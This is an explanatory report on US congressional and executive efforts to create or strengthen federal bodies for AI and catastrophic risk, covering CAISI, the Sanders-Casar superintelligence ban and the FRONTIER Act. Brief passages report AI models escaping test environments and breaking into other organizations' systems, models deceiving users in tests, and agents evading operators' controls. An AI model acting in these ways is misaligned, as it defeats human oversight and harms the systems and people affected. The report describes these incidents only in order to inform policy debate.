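# Why proposals for government agencies on AI and catastrophic risk stall: funding, politics and the record of earlier security agencies

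## How a US agency is created and paid for, and which bodies exist now

Since 2022, American lawmakers have proposed several new federal bodies to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or prepare the country for catastrophes, meaning events with mass casualties or damage on a national or global scale, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a large AI-enabled attack. Some would license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Others would only test those models or advise the president. As of early December 2026, Congress has not created a dedicated AI regulator, an agency with legal power to set binding rules for AI companies. The government's main testing office has about $10 million a year and needs those companies' consent to test their models.

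Observers blame the stall on a shortage of money, rivalry among committees and departments, industry lobbying, or the absence of a disaster that would make voters demand action. Each explanation concerns a different stage in creating a federal agency.

In American government, "agency" can mean a cabinet department, a commission or an office of a dozen people. Independent agencies are outside the cabinet departments, and Congress has usually designed them to give the president less direct control over their leaders.

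### Law or executive decision

Congress can create a new body by passing a law, or the president or the head of a department can create one by order. The executive route is fast because it doesn't require a vote in either chamber of Congress. On 4 October 2026, for example, President Donald Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and named its leaders in the same announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

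A later president can undo what a president creates by executive order. Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An order also cannot appropriate money or give an office powers over private companies that no statute already grants. An order cannot amend a statute either, as a minor example from September 2026 shows. Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the change applies only to non-statutory material. Existing laws keep the old term until Congress amends them.

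A statute is harder to obtain than an executive decision and, for the same reason, harder to undo. Supporters of an existing office therefore often try to codify it (write it into law) so that the executive alone can no longer decide whether it survives.

### From a bill to a working agency

Creating an agency by statute begins with a bill, which any member of the House or Senate can introduce. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. The caucus plans to help write AI legislation and already has more than two dozen members, but it is an informal group with no formal power to move a bill. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by the end lapse. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors of pending AI bills must get them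 enacted by then or introduce them again. One of these bills is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was still rewriting in November.

After a bill is introduced, the speaker of the House or the presiding officer of the Senate refers it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. A bill for an AI agency can involve commerce, science, homeland security, the armed forces and intelligence, so several committees may have jurisdiction. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote. Most bills fail at this stage without anyone having voted against them, which makes it hard to establish why they failed.

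A bill that leaves committee needs time on the floor, and the majority's leaders control the schedule. A simple majority can then pass it in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, because the rules otherwise let a minority talk or threaten to talk without limit (the filibuster). Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending measures, requires only a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Those rules would very probably exclude a regulator's power to license or inspect. Both chambers must pass the same text, which the president can then sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

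Given these odds, the sponsors of a small agency often try to attach it to a large bill that Congress will pass anyway, usually the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Lau and colleagues reported that in November 2026, for instance, lawmakers were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the act for fiscal year 2027.

A US agency needs one law to create it and another to fund it. The first is an authorization, which may also set how much Congress can spend on the agency. The second is an appropriation, which different committees write, normally every year. If Congress authorizes $100 million for a new office, the appropriators may provide all of it, $10 million, or nothing.

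The fiscal year starts on 1 October, and Congress usually hasn't passed its spending bills by then. It instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government mostly at the previous year's levels. An established agency can operate this way for some months, but a new one may have no previous funding to continue. Continuing resolutions also generally forbid starting new activities, so a new agency has to wait unless Congress writes in an exception.

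Next the agency needs a head. For most significant posts, the president nominates someone and the Senate confirms the choice by simple majority. Until then an acting official runs the agency, for a period that federal law limits. Even established agencies have trouble filling the post. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 to protect civilian networks, had only an acting director in early November 2026. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) reported that his legal time was running out and no nominee was in sight. Later that month Trump had a candidate, and senators were questioning him sharply about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, listed the candidate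 among several nominees whose confirmation had met obstacles.

The agency must also hire staff. An office that tests AI models competes for engineers with the companies that build them, which pay far more. Much of the work also requires security clearances, which take months to obtain.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity, went through nearly all of these stages within a year. Congress put it into the defense authorization bill for 2021. Trump vetoed the bill over unrelated provisions, and Congress completed its override on 1 January 2021. The Senate confirmed the first director in June, but the office did not receive its first dedicated appropriation, $21 million in an infrastructure law, until November. Trump replaced the director in November 2026 and chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as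 his nominee. A White House official told MeriTalk that she cannot run the office while she awaits Senate confirmation (*Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in on top of his other duties, which include leading the Super Intelligence Force.

### What "stalled" can mean

People who call a proposal stalled may have any of four outcomes in mind.

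Most often they mean that it was never enacted. Every proposal for a federal AI regulator so far belongs here.

A proposal can also become law in a weakened form. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended a board to protect civil liberties. Congress created one in 2004 but put it inside the White House, under the president whose programs it was supposed to review. A second law made it independent in 2007. A bill for an AI licensing agency could be weakened in the same way and create only an advisory council.

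Congress can create a body by law without funding it. The cyber director's office had no funding for some months. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise it on science, but it never repealed the 1972 law that established the office.

Finally, a body with money and staff can still be sidelined if it has no permanent leader, decision-makers do not consult it, or its findings stay unpublished. This outcome is the hardest to prove because the organization chart and budget line look normal. It can also happen to an office created without a statute.

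The distinction matters because the two failures can have different causes. A lobbying campaign may explain why a bill never left committee without explaining why Congress underfunded an office it had created.

### CAISI and its neighbors

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, the office at the center of the American debate, in November 2023. It placed the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a pivot away from "safety". In autumn 2026, after the order on vocabulary, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it is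 still commonly known as CAISI. Its scientists test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI for dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Developers take part by voluntary agreement. The office's tasks, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include evaluating models and helping industry write voluntary standards. They do not include licensing models, delaying their release or fining their developers. The office has no statute of its own to protect it, and some members of Congress want to write it into law.

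*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) compares CAISI's work to car crash testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars, publishes the data and then prescribes safety standards for manufacturers. CAISI can test AI models if their developers provide access, but it can't impose standards on them. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has more power. In June 2026 it temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, Financial Express noted, but CAISI has no part in that power.

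Reports differ on whether the latest renaming also took the center out of NIST. The Associated Press called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters dispatch of 12 October, called it a Commerce Department unit, which would be true whether or not it had left NIST. Most of the other evidence suggests that it is still part of NIST. In March 2026, before the change, NIST (2026) listed the center among its own AI programs. Since the change, NIST has continued to call it "NIST's" center in announcements and to host its website. The Associated Press also reported that the head of the center's "parent institute" is its acting director, and that person is Arvind Raman, the director of NIST. No published order or notice of a transfer has surfaced, so most likely only the name changed.

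CNA, citing a report by the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who has since lost his job. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

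CAISI may be an example of a funded office that has been sidelined. The first director appointed in 2026 lasted days; the White House had discovered that he once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Fall, left after three months. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. But some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This autumn the center also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, evade their operators' controls. For now, the center still seems to be working but saying much less in public, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight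 its findings carry inside the government.

CISA and the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center also helped write those practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Pentagon's AI office, which supports the military's own use of the technology, took the name Super Intelligence Office in November with no change to its programs, ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported. None of these bodies regulates the companies that develop frontier models.

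### The balance of power from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of November 2026 and take control in January, with Hakeem Jeffries of New York set to become speaker of the House. Trump, a Republican, remains president. On 1 December Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Set against the thresholds for making a law, with every member voting, the numbers look like this:

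| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | at least 259 | none |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | at least 259 | up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democratic chairs will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and bring AI bills to a vote, and a united Democratic Senate can reject Trump's nominees. To create an agency, Democrats need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and then either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. He looks unlikely to sign a bill creating a regulator with binding powers, because he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", Hindustan Times reported, and in September he settled for voluntary commitments from the leading companies. Democrats have more leverage over appropriations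 bills. These also need 60 votes and can be vetoed, but parts of the government shut down if they don't pass, so both parties have a reason to compromise, and a deal could include more money for an existing office.

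## The case for a new, dedicated AI agency

Some Democrats want the incoming majority to do much more than increase an existing office's budget. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has urged her party to make a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence its top priorities from the first day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. She is an original sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would enforce both through a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Other advocates of a dedicated agency have proposed a licensing commission or a smaller safety regulator, often without a pause, but they have much the same reasons for wanting a separate body.

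### Why a separate body

Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the bill in the House, says cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. A health inspector can visit a food truck unannounced and shut it down, but CAISI cannot do either to an AI developer. Casar also told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, which companies base on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

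The office of Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent sponsoring the bill in the Senate, argues that voluntary promises have already failed. Major developers had said they would pause if their systems became hard to operate safely, but his office says none has taken meaningful steps to do so. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists the incidents his office cites, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reported that the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council they were willing to slow down on the day Sanders introduced the bill. But a company that is willing to slow down can change its mind when a competitor doesn't slow down.

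All this supports new legal powers, but Congress could give them to an existing department, so advocates of a new agency also have to explain what is wrong with the existing ones.

One argument for a dedicated agency is that responsibility for AI is already scattering across the government. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of pending bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants NIST to lead the testing of models. If Congress passed all three proposals, two cabinet secretaries could have authority over the same dangerous model on different grounds, and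 each might wait for the other to act. If a single agency were responsible, Congress would know whom to question afterward.

Advocates also want the government's scarce technical staff in one place. CAISI, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon now recruit from the same small pool. A regulator with several hundred specialists could offer them a career and let them compare one company's models with another's. Congress could let it pay above the ordinary federal scale, as it does for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the bank regulators. A new agency would still need help from the Energy Department's laboratories, which hold most of the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon.

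The argument that most clearly favors a separate agency is that an existing one may have conflicting missions. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service later had a similar conflict, since it collected billions of dollars a year from offshore oil companies while inspecting their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, the Obama administration broke up the service and put safety inspection and revenue collection in separate offices.

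Legal scholars made the case for an agency years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Andrew Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), argued that lawsuits and criminal prosecutions would handle advanced algorithms poorly. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and the victim must prove what caused the harm. That is difficult when even the developer cannot fully explain a system's output. State regulators might also set conflicting standards. Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk and set standards for testing them. Only the most dangerous classes would need approval before sale, as new drugs do from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

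The comparison with drugs has a weakness. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, and a clinical trial can measure whether it works. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, so an AI agency would first have to decide which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept from each.

Matthew Scherer proposed a milder agency in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). It would certify AI systems as safe, and developers of certified systems would face limited liability. A company could still sell an uncertified system, but it would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning victims would not have to prove negligence. Companies would have a financial reason to seek certification, and the agency would not need the power to ban anything.

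### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI and create a cabinet-level department to enforce both. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define superintelligence as an AI system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or has the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. The first part was broader when they announced the bill on 3 September. Their original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some current models arguably do already. The later announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders,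 Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, dropped the word "match".

The bill also bans systems with what it calls precursor characteristics. Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Deception could be hard to define in law, since researchers have observed current models misleading users in tests.

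The pause covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or individual arithmetic steps. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly twice as many operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the threshold would cover far more than the newest models. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

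The Standard reports that during the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Models already on the market would apparently stay there, and Casar has assured the public that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". But if read strictly, the ban on modification might also prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a security flaw.

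The pause would start at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit a plan before developing a model, give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, and get approval before release. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

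Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its charter and have to hand its technology to the government for destruction. The sponsors also propose a legal action that would dissolve the company, which they call a "corporate death penalty".

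The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which handles the organization of the executive branch, and the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both will lapse in early January unless Congress acts first. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the proposal, but it faced "long odds" in the Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Democratic control improves the proposal's chance of a hearing, but it still faces the Senate's 60-vote threshold and Trump's veto.

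Critics say the pause would give China and other competitors an advantage. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department toward such an agreement, but the pause would not require one.

### What would happen if Congress refused to fund the department

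Opponents of a new regulator can often weaken it by denying it money or a leader. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, the law withheld some of its powers over non-bank lenders until it had a director. Republican senators then refused to confirm anyone unless Congress restructured the bureau, and the delay suited the companies it was supposed to supervise. President Obama made a disputed temporary appointment, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

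Under the Sanders-Casar bill, delay would hurt AI developers. The bill's pause would stop companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars from training or releasing new models until the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules, and the department could not hire without an appropriation. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for their regulator's budget. Sanders and Casar present the pause as a safety measure, but it would probably affect the politics of funding too.

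Drug companies have a similar incentive. They cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a shortage of reviewers costs them sales. In 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, Congress passed a law, with the industry's support, under which companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers. An AI department might keep this kind of support after the pause ended, because developers would still need its approval for each new model.

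However, the incentive would work only if the bill became law, and it makes the bill less likely to pass. A company that might tolerate an underfunded regulator has a strong reason to oppose a bill that would shut down its research if the regulator were underfunded.

Even after enactment, companies could ask Congress to remove the pause rather than fund the department. Congress could do so without repealing the act, by adding a sentence to a spending bill that forbids the government to use any money to enforce the pause. Since December 2014 it has used such a provision, known as a rider, to stop the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws, although federal law still bans the drug. But a later Congress could drop the rider, and prosecutors could then pursue earlier violations. Because the act carries prison terms of up to 20 years, executives might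 not want to rely on a rider.

The design would also give people who want a permanent pause a reason to withhold money. Under the usual Senate rules, 41 senators could block a bill to fund the department. The length of the pause would also depend on who decides when the department is "fully staffed". Federal agencies nearly always have vacancies, so a president hostile to AI could keep the pause going for years, while a president friendly to the industry could declare a few dozen employees sufficient and have them issue minimal rules.

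Sanders had already tried to use a halt to force action in a March 2026 bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law to protect the public from AI. The pause in the September bill could end without another act of Congress once the department has its staff and rules, although the department would still need money from Congress.

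### A department or an independent agency

The Sanders-Casar department would combine expertise and responsibility, but it would not be independent of the president, who could fire its secretary at any time. If the bill became law before January 2029, Trump would choose the first secretary of artificial intelligence. In Executive Order 14409, he rejected mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard. A secretary who shared that view could approve almost everything.

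Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who will enter the Senate in January, has proposed an independent AI safety agency instead. Crowell & Moring describe his plan as building on the Sanders-Casar proposal. El-Sayed's plan would also ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, and require companies to report breaches. It is still a policy framework, and he cannot introduce a bill until he takes his seat.

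Congress has usually made agencies independent by giving several commissioners fixed terms, limiting how many can belong to one party, and allowing the president to remove them only for misconduct or neglect. These protections have become less reliable. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without alleging misconduct or neglect. An independent AI agency would still be free from a department's commercial goals, but its founders could not count on these protections to hold against a determined president.

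### Earlier proposals and what became of them

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It would have created a five-member commission to regulate large online platforms. He reintroduced it in May 2023 with Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, in wording that covered AI more explicitly, but neither version left committee.

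That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. No bill followed directly from his testimony. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. By September 2026 the Associated Press was again listing him among the industry leaders who wanted more government oversight, though oversight could mean much less than licensing.

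In July 2023 Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, proposed a Digital Consumer Protection Commission with power to license the largest technology platforms. Their bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework in September 2023 for an independent body that would license and audit developers of advanced general-purpose models. They never introduced it as a complete bill.

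The next bipartisan proposal was more modest. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues published a plan to reduce extreme risks from AI, such as its use in making biological weapons. They left open whether a new agency or an existing department should carry it out. The bill they introduced that December would have created an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. It lapsed when Congress adjourned about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

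Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create an evaluation program in the Energy Department. Under the U.S. Senate text, the department would have 90 days to establish the program, and no one could deploy an advanced system without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. According to the tracking site Congress Docket, the bill applies above 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold. It has not become law and will lapse in January.

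Between 2022 and 2025, sponsors moved from free-standing commissions toward offices inside existing departments, but their bills still failed. The cost of building a separate agency therefore cannot fully explain the failures. Partisan disagreement cannot fully explain them either, because several of these proposals had Republican sponsors.

### Cost, obsolescence and capture

A dedicated regulator would cost far more than CAISI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses another technology with catastrophic risks, spends around $1 billion a year. Advocates can answer that it recovers most of this in fees from the companies it regulates. Only a few developers train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, and the largest could easily pay for their own supervision. But fees would not cover the cost of setting up the agency, and a regulator whose budget comes from a handful of companies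 may hesitate to shut one down.

The law could also become obsolete. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model in two years with an eighth of the computing, about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, and fall below the threshold. The secretary's yearly adjustment in the Sanders-Casar bill would partly remedy this. The bill's bans on dangerous characteristics would also depend on what a system can do, regardless of how much computing went into it.

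Advocates of an agency add that specialists can revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute. That is true, but a federal agency must normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. Courts may also strike the rule down. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so Congress would have to spell out the agency's power to update its rules.

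The most serious objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. Licensing could have this effect in AI, since OpenAI or Google can afford a long approval process more easily than a start-up can. Hawley told Altman at the May 2023 hearing that agencies usually end up captured, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Four months later he endorsed a licensing body. Blumenthal warned at the same hearing that companies would outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

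The Federal Aviation Administration shows how this can happen even at a specialized regulator. Congress removed the agency's duty to promote the airline industry in 1996, but the agency still let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than its inspectors did. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI developers similarly know more about their systems than any government office does.

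Advocates of a dedicated agency can reply that the alternatives are at least as exposed to capture by the industry. CAISI depends on developers' permission to test their models, and companies can lobby the Commerce Department as easily as they could lobby a new regulator. Congress could make capture harder by giving a new agency a right of access to developers' models and staff, funding salaries that compete with the industry's, and limiting officials' moves to companies they supervised. The case for a new agency depends heavily on Congress granting these protections, because without them the agency could be as dependent on the companies as CAISI is.

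Some people who share Sanders's fears think a new department is too much to attempt at once. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their bill. He told Roll Call that the problem needs "a more measured approach".

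## The case for strengthening an existing office

Lawmakers who want a smaller step than creating a new agency can start with CAISI, whose scientists already do some of the work that a new agency would have to learn. Many people in Washington consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in the government, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Five leading developers already let the office test their unreleased models. A new regulator could demand the same access by law, but it would still need people who know how to test the models, and it would probably try to hire CAISI's staff.

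Building on an existing office is also faster. CAISI could keep testing models while Congress debated its powers and the Commerce Department carried out whatever Congress decided. The Sanders-Casar department would need a secretary, staff and rules before it could issue its first charter. Congress built on an existing office when it created CISA in 2018, largely by renaming and reorganizing a Department of Homeland Security directorate.

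The political argument may be the strongest. From January, Democrats will need the votes of at least four Republican senators and, in practice, Trump's signature to pass a bill. Some Republicans who would never vote for a new regulator will vote for CAISI. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, presented the office as a way to carry out Trump's AI plan. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he tied it to defending critical infrastructure and competing with China. Democrats can support the office because the Biden administration founded it.

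### What H.R. 9363 would do

The main bill of this kind is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three other Republicans, including Babin. A week later the House Science Committee replaced the original text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

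The bill would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials. The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish the center within NIST and three months to appoint a director. The center would test AI systems for risks to national and economic security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. It would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards.

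American developers would still choose whether to submit their models. The text denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the center could not delay a model it found dangerous.

Two provisions would raise the center's standing inside the government. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center could also pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns, well above the ordinary federal scale. As worded, the cap of 15 might also cover the center's other employees, although the bill's sponsor has treated it as a limit on the experts alone.

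Other provisions are weaker than supporters of the office might expect. The center would close after five years unless Congress renewed it. The bill allows but does not require the secretary to study moving the center out of NIST, and only to another part of the Commerce Department. Publishing test results would be optional, so the center could keep withholding its reports on particular models, as it has since the summer. The version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) drafted for introduction required the director to publish the center's standards and best practices, but the committee's substitute dropped that requirement.

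A confidentiality clause could matter more than any of these. It would bar any government, federal or local, from using information that a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. Companies could then volunteer for testing with less fear of producing evidence against themselves. But if Congress also gave the commerce secretary power to stop a dangerous model, the developer could argue that the secretary must ignore whatever it had shown CAISI, which might be the best evidence of the danger. Congress would have to reconcile the two laws.

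### The unanimous vote and what followed

On 25 June the committee approved the bill 29 to 0. The House Science Committee record shows that members added some duties by voice vote, including helping to develop standards for AI agents and following trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the authorized budget from $20 million a year to $100 million and to remove the limit on experts, then withdrew both. He said nobody yet knew how much money the center needed and that this would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

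The vote shows that members of both parties want CAISI to exist, but they may still disagree about how strong it should be, because the committee put off the hardest questions and the bill imposes no obligations on companies. Rep. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the package of ten bills considered that day and hoped the House would pass it before the end of the Congress. Her office complained, however, that Republicans had voted down or blocked several Democratic proposals on the package.

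The full House does not appear to have taken up H.R. 9363. In early August the bill-tracking site Modern Action still listed the committee vote as the latest action, and no record of a floor vote has surfaced since. House leaders often pass uncontroversial bills under a quick procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the unanimous committee vote would make this bill a natural candidate. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by early January.

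The same thing happened two years earlier. In September 2024 the committee approved nine AI bills (Axios, 2024). One of them, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have written the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, into law. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* describes the bill's purpose as American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, words that the 2026 bill's statement of purpose omits. A Senate committee had approved a similar measure that July. Neither became law before the Congress ended in January 2025.

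Even bills that give universities money and computers can stall. The CREATE AI Act, a companion measure that would give academic researchers access to computing power for AI, passed the House committee in 2024 and again, by 29 to 0, in June 2026, but it has not become law either.

### Bills that would add powers

Other members of Congress want existing bodies to do more than test models under voluntary agreements. Their bills differ on which department would act and whether it could act before a disaster or only afterward.

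| Bill | Host | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Test models with the developer's consent | Cannot regulate |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary and a new under secretary | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary can ignore the under secretary's advice |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, in the Defense Department | Review models before release | Developer can release the model if the government misses its deadline |
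| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Order a shutdown | Requires a catastrophic incident |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | New board inside CISA, in Homeland Security | Investigate major cyber and AI incidents | Cannot regulate or enforce |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It had 11 co-sponsors by November, Crowell & Moring reported. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing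 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

If the commerce secretary found that such a risk was imminent, the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The secretary would have to explain the finding in writing, but *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, notes that a provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination.

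Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire auditors licensed by the government. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. Developers that broke the auditing rules could pay up to $1 million a day.

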